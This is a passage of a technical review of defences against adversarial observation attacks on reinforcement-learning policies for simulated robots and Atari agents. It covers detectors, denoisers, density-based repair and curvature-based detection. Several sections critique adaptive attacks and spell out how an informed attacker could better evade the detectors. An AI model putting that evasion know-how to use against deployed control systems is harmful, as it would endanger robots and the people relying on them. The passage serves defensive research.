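The detector trains on clean observations because it has to learn only what normal sequences look like. The denoiser has to turn an altered observation into the clean one, so it can't train on clean data alone, which would teach it to copy its input. It has the same architecture as the detector and nearly the same objective, but its encoder receives an observation $\bar o_t$ that may be altered, and its decoder must produce the clean $o_t$. Xiong's team can also add a penalty for any change that an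 attack still causes in the policy's action after denoising. Robust training normally uses such a penalty to train the policy, but here it trains only the denoiser.

### Attacked data without an attacked robot

Collecting altered observations from a robot under attack could damage the robot, so Xiong and colleagues recorded the robots while they were not under attack. They used 10,000 episodes of 1,000 observations each for the three simpler robots and 20,000 for the other two. For each recorded observation, they then computed the change an attacker would have made. This gave them pairs of altered and clean observations without a robot ever acting on an altered one.

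They studied four attacks, but could use only two of them in this way:

- The *opposite attack* pushes the policy's action as far as possible from its normal choice, so computing it requires only the policy.
- The *Q-function attack* looks for the false observation $\hat o$ that minimises $Q(o,\pi(\hat o))$. It also needs an estimate of $Q$, which can come from clean play.
- The *optimal attack* is the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which has to practise against a running robot.
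- The *enchanting attack* follows a harmful plan, as in the Atari games, but makes a new plan at every step. The planning normally requires running the robot under attack as well.

The denoiser was trained on the first two attacks but handled the other two almost as well. Across all the policies tested, its average error per coordinate was about 0.036 on the first two and 0.038 on the others.

The recordings still differ from a real attack. The recorded robot never received the altered observations, so it keeps walking normally after each one. A robot under attack may already be stumbling when the next false observation arrives, and neither network was trained on data from stumbling robots.

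### Returns with and without the defence

The tests used five MuJoCo tasks, each with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3. A TD3 policy always gives the same action for the same observation. The perturbation budget was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other three tasks. The attacker altered observations only when the estimated value of the robot's situation was low, for example when it was about to fall. The table gives each policy's return without an attacker and its lowest return under any of the four attacks.

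| Robot and policy | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Worst attack, undefended | Worst attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,607 | 3,506 | 267 | 2,219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,206 | 3,201 | 217 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,719 | 4,712 | 187 | 4,005 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,007 | 3,980 | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,790 | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 8,069 | 7,634 | 274 | 3,765 |
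| Ant, TD3 | 5,805 | 5,804 | −893 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,698 | 5,538 | −351 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,531 | 5,438 | 420 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,568 | 4,429 | 396 | 1,695 |

The defence raised the return in all 40 combinations of policy and attack, though by very different amounts. Under the optimal attack, the Hopper-TD3 return rose from 267 to 2,814, or 78% of its normal return. Under the Q-function attack, the Ant-PPO return rose from −157 to 1,042, only 18% of normal. Under the enchanting attack, the Walker2d-PPO return rose only from 1,582 to 1,741.

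Some differences may be due to chance, since the tables give no measure of spread. In three cases, the policy earned more reward with both an attack and the defence than with neither. The largest gap is in Walker2d-PPO, which earned 4,737 with the defence under the Q-function attack and 4,007 with no attack or defence.

The detectors' accuracy on clean play was between 0.95 and 0.99. With no attacks present, every mistake is a false alarm, so the false-positive rate was 1% to 5%. At 5%, a 1,000-step episode contains about 50 false alarms. HalfCheetah-TD3 and Walker2d-PPO both had that rate, but HalfCheetah-TD3 lost 9% of its clean return and Walker2d-PPO lost only 1%. How much a false alarm lowers the return therefore depends heavily on how well the policy performs with the replacement observation.

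For tests under attack, Xiong and colleagues report the *F1 score*, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the *miss rate*, which is the share of altered observations that the detector fails to flag. The paper's text attributes the lowest F1 scores, 0.82 and 0.88, to Hopper-PPO, with miss rates of 0 and 1%, but its table lists those scores under Hopper-TD3, with miss rates of 0 and 7%. According to the text, all other F1 scores are above 0.94 and all other miss rates are below 4%, but the table includes an F1 score of 0.93 and miss rates of up to 8%. Despite these small discrepancies, the results show that the detectors catch most of these attacks.

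An F1 score of 0.82 with no misses means about 30% of the alarms were false. If the false-positive rate under attack was the same 1% as in clean play, the attacker altered only about 2% of the observations. Otherwise, the detector raised more false alarms during attacks, perhaps because a robot knocked off course produces unusual readings even when nobody alters them.

The detector network learns from clean data only, but tuning its threshold required attacked observations, because Xiong's team chose the threshold to bring the miss rate close to zero and then to make the F1 score as high as possible. The paper doesn't say whether these observations came from attacks other than those used for testing. If they came from the test attacks, the reported rates are somewhat optimistic.

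The poor result for Ant-PPO is surprising because its detector had an F1 score of 0.99 and missed almost nothing, and its denoiser had an average error of only 0.024. A theorem in the paper suggests one explanation. It combines the bound by Zhang and colleagues on the loss in value with the assumption that a change of size $e$ in the observation moves the policy's average action by at most $Le$. If every motor command has standard deviation $\sigma$, the argument gives

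$$\text{loss in value}\ \le\ \frac{\alpha L}{2\sigma}\ \max_{o,\hat o}\ \|\mathrm{den}(\hat o)-o\|_2,$$

with the same very large constant $\alpha$ as before. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything, and it assumes that every attacked observation goes through the denoiser. But it depends on the largest repair error, not the average one. Ant's observations contain 111 numbers, so a low average can hide a large error in the few that matter most to the policy.

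Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with policies that Zhang's team had trained against a learned adversary. The defended policies did better on average across the four attacks on 6 of 10 benchmarks and had the better worst-case return on 5. The ten comparisons are not independent, because each task has only one adversarially trained policy, which is compared with both the defended TD3 policy and the defended PPO policy. The defended TD3 policies had the higher average in four of the five tasks, and the defended PPO policies did in two. TD3 also had a higher clean return than PPO in every task, so part of its advantage may come from the original policy. With no attacker present, the defended policies did better in nine of the ten comparisons and were almost level in the tenth.

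### An informed attack that often did less harm

Xiong and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector and the denoiser. The adaptive versions of the opposite, Q-function and enchanting attacks target the combined denoiser and policy, $\pi(\mathrm{den}(\hat o))$, and include a term meant to mislead the detector. For the optimal attack, the adversary is trained against the defended robot.

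The adaptive attack cut the defended return by at most 28%, from 3,516 to about 2,530, for Ant-TD3 under the opposite attack. But the return rose in 23 of the 40 combinations. The largest rise was 63%, from 2,219 to about 3,617, for Hopper-TD3 under the opposite attack. Hopper-TD3's return without any attack is 3,607, so the adaptive attack did no measurable damage in this case.

An informed attacker can always use the unaware attack instead, so a well-optimised adaptive attack should never do less harm, except by chance. A 63% rise in return therefore suggests that the adaptive attack was poorly optimised. If the attacker uses whichever attack does more harm, the worst-case return is lower than in the table for only four of the ten policies, by 6% to 17%.

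The paper attributes the rises to the attacker having to predict the effect of a change when both defence networks draw random codes, and having to fool the policy and the detector together. These difficulties are real, but the unaware attack faced the same random draws and the same detector and often did more damage. An attacker can also reduce the effect of randomness by averaging over many draws, which the paper doesn't mention trying.

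The design of the attack provides a better explanation. When the detector raises no alarm, the observation goes straight to the policy without passing through the denoiser. An attacker who avoids the alarm should therefore target $\pi(\hat o)$, while one who accepts the alarm should target $\pi(\mathrm{den}(\hat o))$. The adaptive attack is optimised to avoid the alarm while targeting $\pi(\mathrm{den}(\hat o))$, so when it does avoid the alarm, its change has been optimised for a denoiser that isn't used.

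The term for the detector is also questionable. The main text says that the attacker should reduce the reconstruction error. In the appendix, the attacker instead maximises $\|\mathrm{det}(\hat o)-o\|_\infty$, the gap between the detector's reconstruction and the clean observation. The alarm depends on the distance between the reconstruction and the altered observation, and by the triangle inequality

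$$\|\mathrm{det}(\hat o)-\hat o\|_\infty\ \ge\ \|\mathrm{det}(\hat o)-o\|_\infty-\varepsilon.$$

With a budget of 0.075, a gap of 0.2 means a reconstruction error of at least 0.125. Making the gap large can therefore set off the alarm the attacker wants to avoid. This may be only a misprint, as the paper is inconsistent about signs elsewhere. It defines the denoiser's objective as something to maximise but later treats a small value as good.

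Neither problem affects the optimal attack, whose adversary learns from the robot's return. Yet the adaptive version of this attack did less harm than the unaware version on five of the ten policies, although one difference was only 1%. Too little training is a likely cause, since the adversary could have started from the unaware attack and improved on it. The published adaptive results therefore probably overstate how well the defence would work against a competent informed attacker.

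### Repair from stored experience

At FinPlan 2022, a workshop on planning in finance, Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues presented a defence that uses no neural networks. Their paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, describes a method that compares new experience with a stored collection. They chose it because Carlini and Wagner had found that detectors built from a second neural network performed worst in image classification, since an attacker can find an input that fools both networks.

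The method stores transitions from 500 clean episodes. Each transition contains a state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so that small departures from its usual path also count as normal. The detector then estimates how densely the stored transitions surround a new one, for example by counting those within a fixed radius. It raises an alarm if the density is lower than for any stored transition. Setting this threshold requires no examples of attacks.

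To repair a flagged state, the method finds the $k$ stored transitions with the most similar $s$, $a$ and $r$, and combines their next states:

$$\hat s'=\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,s'_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the distances and add up to 1. The search leaves out the new observation, so the attacker can't use it to steer the replacement. The denoiser of Xiong and colleagues takes the altered observation as input. This preserves useful information, since the true reading must lie within the attack budget of the altered one, but it gives the attacker some influence over the repair. If the observation is replaced entirely, the next search starts from the replacement, so errors can build up over several attacked steps.

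Villanueva and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems with agents that look up their actions in a table. The attacks added random noise, or moved the agent by one cell in a grid game. Their timing could depend on the agent's value estimates, but they didn't optimise the direction of the change. In a first test, the researchers replaced every flagged state with the true one. The three best detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on attacked and clean observations) above 0.9 in every task, provided that the researchers chose the right data scaling for each one.

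They then used the actual repairs. Their measure of success is 0 if the defence makes no difference and 1 if it fully restores normal performance. It comes from a statistical test, so it isn't a percentage of the return. In Cart Pole, a detector based on the number of nearby transitions scored 0.96 against attacks at random moments but −0.11 against those at moments when the agent's estimated value was high. These high-value moments come in long runs and can start early, so repair errors accumulated until the detector failed.

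Another detector modelled the clean transitions with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. In Cart Pole, its accuracy was 1.00 with perfect repair and random timing. With actual repairs, its success score fell to −1.71, much worse than no defence. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, as the detector treated even slightly inaccurate repairs triggered by its own alarms as abnormal.

Villanueva's team did not test the method against adaptive attacks. Avoiding neural networks doesn't prevent such attacks, because an attacker who knows the stored transitions can look for a harmful state close to them. The method would also be harder to use on Humanoid, whose states have 376 numbers, compared with two to four in the tested tasks. With that many numbers, the nearest stored transition may be too different to provide a good replacement.

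### Repairing one sensor or part of an image

Some newer systems identify which part of the observation is wrong and repair only that part. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) monitor a simulated four-legged robot using a simple model that splits each motor command into a regular gait and corrections due to individual sensors. When the corrections become abnormal, the monitor picks the sensor that best explains them. It then replaces that sensor's reading with the normal value for that moment in the stride, or subtracts an estimated bias.

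In 640 episodes with a faulty sensor, the robot walked successfully in 259 without repair and in 382 with the monitor. When the researchers told the repair system which sensor was faulty, the robot walked successfully in 451. The monitor did worse than this partly because it can't raise an alarm until about 5.5 seconds into an episode. It raised no false alarms in 64 episodes without faults, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.7% per episode. These episodes tested faults rather than attacks, and an attacker who changes every reading slightly would leave no single sensor to replace.

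*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* applies a similar idea to adversarial patches in a robot's camera image. The defence uses the robot's joint sensors and the known shape of its arm to calculate where the arm should appear. It then checks which parts of the image look like a robot to the policy's vision network. The detection score is

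$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of robot-like features in image region $k$, and $d_k$ is the distance from that region to the nearest place where the arm should be. A patch that looks like a second arm to the network raises the score. After an alarm, the defence computes which regions outside the arm contribute most to the mismatch. It hides them from the vision network one after another until the score drops below the threshold or it reaches a limit.

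In simulated tasks, the defence detected patches more accurately than existing detectors and helped the robot succeed much more often under attack. It was also effective in tests on a real robot arm. In two adaptive tests, the attacker tried either to preserve the features of the real arm or to keep the detection score low, and both restrictions made the attack less effective. The method depends on accurate camera calibration.

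*RECLAIM* (2026) also defends a fixed robot policy against patches, but it chooses a repair by comparing the policy's responses to different versions of the same image.

### Waiting for an alarm

The diffusion models described earlier repair every observation, whereas Xiong's denoiser runs only after an alarm. Waiting for an alarm protects performance on clean observations but makes the repair depend on the detector. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compared constant repair with repair only when image quality was poor, using a robot policy whose camera images became noisy and partly blocked during a task. Repair improved success after the corruption began and had little overall effect on clean runs, but these corruptions were not optimised attacks.

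Other work studies repair and assumes a detector already exists. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, use a diffusion model to reconstruct traffic readings for a traffic-light controller. In their best case, an attack raised the average journey time to 521 seconds. An earlier repair method brought it down to 388 seconds and MDRC to 286, although the earlier method did better in some other cases. MDRC adds about 28 milliseconds to a one-second control cycle, so speed is not a problem. However, the experiments applied it to every attacked observation, so they don't measure the effect of missed attacks. The attacks described as adaptive are aimed at the controller and not the repair model, so they are unaware attacks in the sense used here.

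In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the defence for a simulated cart and pole assumes that the detector misses 30% of attacks. The controller is a classical one, not a learned policy.

Even a perfect replacement restores only the observation. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that the robot may already have moved itself or nearby objects into positions they would never have reached without the attack. The policy has to continue from there after clean observations return. If a walking robot has already fallen over, for example, an accurate description of its position may not help it much.

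## Detecting attacks by the curvature of the policy's loss

Frame prediction and denoising both need a second network alongside the policy. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) describes a detector that uses only the policy itself. The detector changes each observation slightly and measures how strongly the policy still prefers the same action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen expect this measurement to differ at attacked observations, because an attacker has searched for a nearby input at which the policy prefers a bad action.

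The method, *identification of non-robust directions*, has a first-order version, which serves as a baseline, and a second-order version, which is the main proposal.

### The loss and its response to noise

Both versions use a loss $J(s,\tau)$, the cross-entropy between a target distribution $\tau$ over actions and the policy's own action distribution:

$$J(s,\tau)=-\sum_a \tau(a)\ln\pi(a|s)$$

The detector has no label for the correct action, so it uses the policy's most probable action $a^*$ as the target. It computes $a^*$ at the observation it is checking and keeps it fixed while varying the input. The loss then reduces to $-\ln\pi(a^*|s)$. If the policy gives $a^*$ a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105, and at a probability of 0.8 it is 0.223.

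The first-order score is the change in loss after adding a little random Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$K(s,\eta)=J(s+\eta,a^*)-J(s,a^*)$$

If the loss were linear near $s$, this would equal $\nabla_s J\cdot\eta$. The average score would then be zero for both clean and attacked observations, and only the spread could differ. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the averages were reasonably well separated, so the linear approximation can't be accurate.

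The next term of the expansion explains the difference. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, the average score is roughly

$$\mathbb E[K]\approx\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, adds up the curvature along every pixel. On average, then, the "first-order" score already measures curvature. But the detector takes a single random draw, and the slope can easily hide the curvature in one draw.

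### Measuring curvature with one extra step

The second-order score removes the slope by subtracting it. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ and compares the new loss with a straight-line prediction:

$$L(s,\eta)=J(s+\eta,a^*)-\big[J(s,a^*)+\nabla_s J(s,a^*)\cdot\eta\big]$$

Suppose the probability of the preferred action falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which raises the loss by 0.118. If the rise estimated from the gradient is 0.168, the score is 0.118 − 0.168 = −0.05. A negative score means the loss bends downwards, below the straight line given by the gradient. For a small step, the score is approximately $\tfrac12\eta^\top H\eta$. The paper omits the factor of one half, which doesn't affect detection because the factor scales every score equally and the detector sets its threshold from recorded scores.

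Ideally, the detector would find the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, the most negative curvature in any direction. For a standard Atari input of 28,224 numbers, however, $H$ has nearly 800 million entries. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore measure the curvature in one direction, given by the signs of the gradient:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J)}{\lVert\nabla_s J\rVert_2}$$

Independent work gives some support for using the gradient. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how well the gradient lines up with the direction of largest curvature in an image classifier. The average alignment was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. But the paper measured alignment with the largest positive curvature, whereas the detector looks for negative curvature and keeps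 only the signs of the gradient.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Let the agent play without an attacker, compute $L$ at every observation, and record the mean $\bar L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$.
2. Choose $t$ so that an acceptable share of these clean scores, such as 1%, lies more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean.
3. During later play, compute the gradient, the step and the score for each new observation.
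4. Raise an alarm if $|L-\bar L|>t\,\sigma_L$.

Each check takes one gradient computation and two evaluations of the policy, one of which the agent needs anyway to choose its action. FGSM needs a similar gradient and took about 2 milliseconds in tests by Tekgul's team, so the detector should easily run between two Atari decisions. It needs no examples of attacks and no training beyond the calibration. However, it requires a finite set of actions, so it can't be used unchanged on robots that choose motor forces from a continuous range.

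### Why an attack limits negative curvature

The theoretical argument treats the attacker as minimising

$$f(s)=J(s,\tau)+D(s),$$

where $\tau$ now puts all its weight on the bad action the attacker wants, and $D$ is a convex penalty that grows with distance from the clean observation $s_0$. If the attack succeeds, the bad action becomes the policy's most probable one, so the detector measures the same loss that the attacker minimised.

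Proposition 3.4 in the paper concerns a local minimum $s^*$ of $f$, where no small change can reduce the total. If the curvature of $D$ is at most $c$ in every direction, the curvature of $J$ at $s^*$ is at least $-c$ in every direction. The proof is short:

1. At a local minimum, $f$ can't curve downwards in any direction. For every direction $v$ of length 1, therefore, $v^\top\nabla^2 f(s^*)\,v\ge 0$.
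2. The curvature of $f$ is the sum of the curvatures of its two parts, so $v^\top\nabla^2J(s^*,\tau)\,v+v^\top\nabla^2D(s^*)\,v\ge0$.
3. The second term is at most $c$, so the first must be at least $-c$. This includes the direction in which $J$ has its most negative curvature.

If $J$ curved downwards more sharply than the penalty curved upwards, the attacker could lower the total by moving a little further, so the point would not be a minimum.

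Suppose the observation is a single number and the penalty is $(s-s_0)^2$, which has curvature 2. With a step of 0.1, the score at the attacked observation is at least about

$$-\tfrac12\times2\times0.1^2=-0.01.$$

At a clean observation where the loss has curvature −10, the score is about $-\tfrac12\times10\times0.1^2=-0.05$. A detector could easily tell the two apart.

### Gaps in the argument

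The proposition does not cover clean observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that training adjusts the network's weights to work well across many observations but never adjusts an observation to suit the network, so no optimisation limits negative curvature at a clean observation. This argument allows strongly negative curvature there but does not show that it should be expected. The evidence for it comes from experiments on Atari games, in which clean scores were negative and mostly close together, while attacked scores were clearly higher.

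A second difficulty is that Atari policies normally use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which make the outputs piecewise linear functions of the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the exact second derivatives of such outputs are zero. The cross-entropy is convex within each linear piece, so its exact curvature is never negative at clean or attacked observations. The proposition therefore holds everywhere and can't be used to tell clean observations from attacked ones. Negative scores appear only because the detector's step is large enough to cross from one linear piece to another.

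The argument can be repaired by applying it directly to that step. Take the penalty $D(s)=\tfrac c2\lVert s-s_0\rVert^2$ and assume that the attacker couldn't have lowered $f$ by taking the detector's step, so $f(s^*+\eta)\ge f(s^*)$. Expanding the penalty gives

$$J(s^*+\eta)-J(s^*)\ \ge\ -c\,(s^*-s_0)\cdot\eta-\tfrac c2\lVert\eta\rVert^2.$$

If the loss has a gradient at the minimum, it must cancel that of the penalty, so $\nabla_s J(s^*)=-c\,(s^*-s_0)$. Substituting this leaves

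$$L(s^*,\eta)\ \ge\ -\tfrac c2\lVert\eta\rVert^2.$$

This is the bound in the one-number example, now without any second derivatives.

The bound still depends on the length of the detector's step, which varies because the formula for $\eta$ divides by the size of the gradient. A gradient ten times smaller gives a step ten times longer. In the example, an attacked observation checked with a step of 0.3 could score as low as −0.09, below the clean observation's −0.05. A high score can therefore result from either a large gradient or mild curvature.

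Finally, real attacks need not reach a local minimum. FGSM takes only one step. Projected gradient descent has a fixed budget instead of a gradual penalty, so no finite $c$ describes its limit. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that practical attacks violate their assumption, and they use the proposition as a qualitative guide.

### Detection rates on seven Atari games

They tested the detector on agents trained with a variant of DQN in seven Atari games: Riverraid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. Besides FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, they used four others. *MI-FGSM* repeats the FGSM step, keeping some of the direction of earlier steps. The *Nesterov momentum* attack does the same but computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current point. *DeepFool* repeatedly moves the input towards the nearest point where a linear approximation of the network would change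 its decision. The *elastic-net* attack adds an $L_1$ penalty to the Carlini-Wagner method, which favours changing fewer pixels.

For comparison, they adapted a test from image classification, published by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*. This *odds-ratio test* measures how random noise shifts a network's preference between two classes. If $f_y$ is the network's score for its chosen class $y$ and $f_z$ is its score for another class $z$, the test computes

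$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big].$$

It averages this over many noise samples, standardises the result using clean data for that pair of classes, and raises an alarm if any class $z$ gains too much. The idea is that noise partly undoes an attack and moves the scores back towards the original class. For an agent, actions take the place of classes.

The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. The averages weight the seven games equally.

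| Attack | Second-order: range over games | Second-order: average | First-order: average | Odds-ratio test: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 0.998 | 0.771 | 0.619 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.910–1.000 | 0.983 | 0.815 | 0.685 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.964 | 0.805 | 0.712 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.929 | 0.770 | 0.435 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.855 | 0.549 | 0.036 |
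| Elastic net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.800 | 0.503 | 0.101 |

The second-order score had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. The first-order score did slightly better against the Nesterov attack in Alien and Seaquest. The largest gap between the two versions was in Robotank, where the second-order score detected 90% of the DeepFool observations and the first-order score detected 27%.

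The detection results across attacks don't fit the theory well. Carlini-Wagner is closest to the attack in the proposition, since it explicitly minimises a loss plus a squared distance, yet it was among the hardest to detect. FGSM, which isn't designed to reach a minimum, was the easiest. The size of the perturbation may matter more than whether the search converged, since Carlini-Wagner keeps its changes as small as possible.

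The odds-ratio test performed far worse on agents than on images. Roth and colleagues reported that on their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it caught 99.1% of projected gradient descent attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. On one CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. In Seaquest, it flagged only 0.4% of Carlini-Wagner observations at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flagged attacked frames less often than clean ones.

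The stricter false-positive rate explains part of the gap. Another possible reason is that a photograph usually has one correct label, while several actions in a game may be almost equally good. When they are, noise can shift the agent's preferences a lot even without an attack. The training method may matter too. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced smaller input gradients near the decision boundary than supervised learning did. A test tuned on ordinary classifiers may therefore not suit agents.

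Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen say they were the first to investigate detecting adversarial manipulations in deep reinforcement learning. That is wrong, because the visual foresight detector dates from 2017. A survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), lists both methods. Their narrower claim to be the first to look for attacks in the policy's loss landscape is more plausible. They didn't compare their detector with visual foresight or any other detector built for agents, so their results can't show which works best.

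### When the attacker targets the score

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tested attackers who knew about the detector. They began with *feature matching*, a general attack on detectors that alters an input so that the network's outputs resemble those for a clean input that leads to a different decision. They used up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, with step sizes from 0.01 down to one millionth. In the six games tested, the odds-ratio test detected only 0.6% to 1.6% of the altered observations, no better than chance at a false-positive rate of 1%. The second-order score still detected 86% to 99%.

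That doesn't mean the second-order detector is hard to evade, because feature matching doesn't target its score. A second attack did, by adding the score to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{\hat s}\ k\,J(\hat s)+\lVert\hat s-s\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,L(\hat s)$$

Here $J$ is the attack's own version of the loss, $k$ is the weight on misleading the policy, and $\lambda$ is the weight on lowering the detection score. The score contains the sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere and so can't guide gradient descent. The attack therefore uses a smooth substitute when it computes gradients. A version that left out the sign did significantly worse. The researchers allowed up to 30,000 iterations and searched over the learning rate, $\lambda$ and the confidence with which the policy had to choose the wrong action.

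The first-order detector uses random noise, so the attack on it averaged the loss over 50 noise samples. The table gives the true-positive rates, again at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Game | Second-order: ordinary Carlini-Wagner | Second-order: feature matching | Second-order: adaptive Carlini-Wagner | First-order: ordinary Carlini-Wagner | First-order: adaptive Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
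| Riverraid | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.346 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.863 | 0.849 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.902 | 0.445 | 0.642 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.955 | 0.381 | 0.516 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.988 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.850 | Not tested | 0.712 | 0.494 | 0.325 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.898 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.097 |

Detection by the second-order score fell from 0.945 to 0.445 in Alien and from 0.723 to 0.381 in Seaquest, but only from 0.988 to 0.849 in RoadRunner. On average over the seven games, it fell from 0.855 to 0.629. In Seaquest, Boxing and Robotank, the detector caught feature matching more often than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

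Even the lowest detection rate, 38% of altered frames in Seaquest, is useful against a long attack. If the detector's errors were independent, the chance of missing ten altered frames in a row would be below 1%. Real errors are correlated, so the actual chance is higher. An attacker who needs only one bad action at a critical moment would escape detection about 62% of the time in that game.

These results are for the least detectable attack settings among those that reduced the attack's impact on the agent's performance by at most 10%. The researchers set this limit because they found that making a perturbation harder to detect also made it less likely to change the agent's action.

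Korkmaz had earlier defined impact as the share of the possible loss in score that an attack causes:

$$I=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{score under attack}}{\text{clean score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

The Carlini-Wagner attack had an impact of 0.995 in Pong, leaving the agent with an average score of −20.8. If the later tests used the same measure, the limit allowed only attacks that kept the agent's score at about −17 or below. An attack with half the original impact would reduce a 21-point win to a draw. An attacker might accept that if the attack almost always escaped detection, but the paper doesn't report how detection falls as the attacker gives up more impact.

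The adaptive attack's objective could also be better. It only pushes the score down, but the detector flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Searching over $\lambda$ partly makes up for this, since a moderate value can leave the score in the normal range, but one fixed weight won't suit every observation. An attacker would do better to aim for the clean average by penalising $(L(\hat s)-\bar L)^2$.

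Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen cite the proposition as support for a fundamental trade-off between misleading the policy and keeping the score low. The experiments suggest a trade-off for this attack, but the proposition can't establish one for an informed attacker because it assumes that the attacker minimises only $J+D$. Adding $\lambda L$ changes the objective, and the new minimum may be at a point where $J$ curves downwards more sharply than $-c$.

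The attack would be too slow to run during a game, and the paper doesn't test a universal perturbation aimed at both the policy and the score.

### Robust policies and attacks without optimisation

No independent replication of these results appears to have been published, and the original tests used only policies without robust training. This omission is important because training with a penalty on sensitivity to perturbations may remove the difference in curvature that the detector relies on. Such training has become a standard defence, according to Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

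The clearest measurements come from image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training (further training on attacked images) sharply reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. They also showed that penalising curvature directly made networks more robust, so the reduction at least partly explains why adversarial training works. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured the effect in large networks trained on ImageNet. The largest curvature was more than a million times smaller in robust networks than in ordinary ones, and the gradient was about a hundred times smaller.

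The detector's score depends on the curvature divided by the square of the gradient, because the step length is inversely proportional to the gradient. If both changes carried over to a policy, the scores would shrink by a factor of about $10^6/100^2=100$. Calibration could correct for that if clean and attacked scores shrank by the same factor. But if robust training changed the clean curvature in the one-number example from −10 to −1, the clean score would be −0.005. That is above the lower limit of −0.01 for an attacked observation, so the proposition would no longer give a reason to expect clean and attacked scores to differ.

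Clean and attacked inputs may still differ in robust networks. In the ImageNet study, the gradient of both robust networks grew considerably from a clean image to its attacked version. The curvature also rose in the network trained with a gradient penalty. But the study measured the size of the curvature and not its sign, so it doesn't show whether this detector would detect the attacks.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) compared gradients in ordinary and robustly trained Atari policies. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient varied much more from one observation to the next in the robust policy. The detector's step length would also vary more, which would probably spread out the scores for clean observations and force a looser threshold.

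The same study also looks for attacks by finding the single input direction in which the policy's loss is most sensitive overall across a set of observations. It then measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the sensitivity in clean play lies along the direction found in another set. In Pong, two clean sets scored 0.49, while a set altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.04. In Freeway, the scores were 0.99 for clean play and 0.95 under the same attack, so the measure barely distinguished the two. The measure also requires a collection of observations, ten episodes in the study, so it can't be used to check a single frame as it arrives.

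The theory doesn't cover deliberate changes that involve no optimisation. In Korkmaz's 2023 tests of simple image changes, rotating the Pong screen by 3 degrees reduced an ordinary policy's score to −20.6, about as low as the Carlini-Wagner attack did. In James Bond, changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for Carlini-Wagner. An attacker can make such changes without searching for a minimum of the policy's loss, so the proposition gives no reason to expect unusual curvature at the resulting observations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen didn't test their detector on changes of this kind.

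Unusual curvature may also have causes other than an attack. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses differences in the curvature of the loss to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It measures the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian rather than the score used here, so the result may not carry over. If it does, the detector would raise false alarms on clean observations that the policy rarely saw in training, and setting the threshold on a normal run of the same game wouldn't reveal this.

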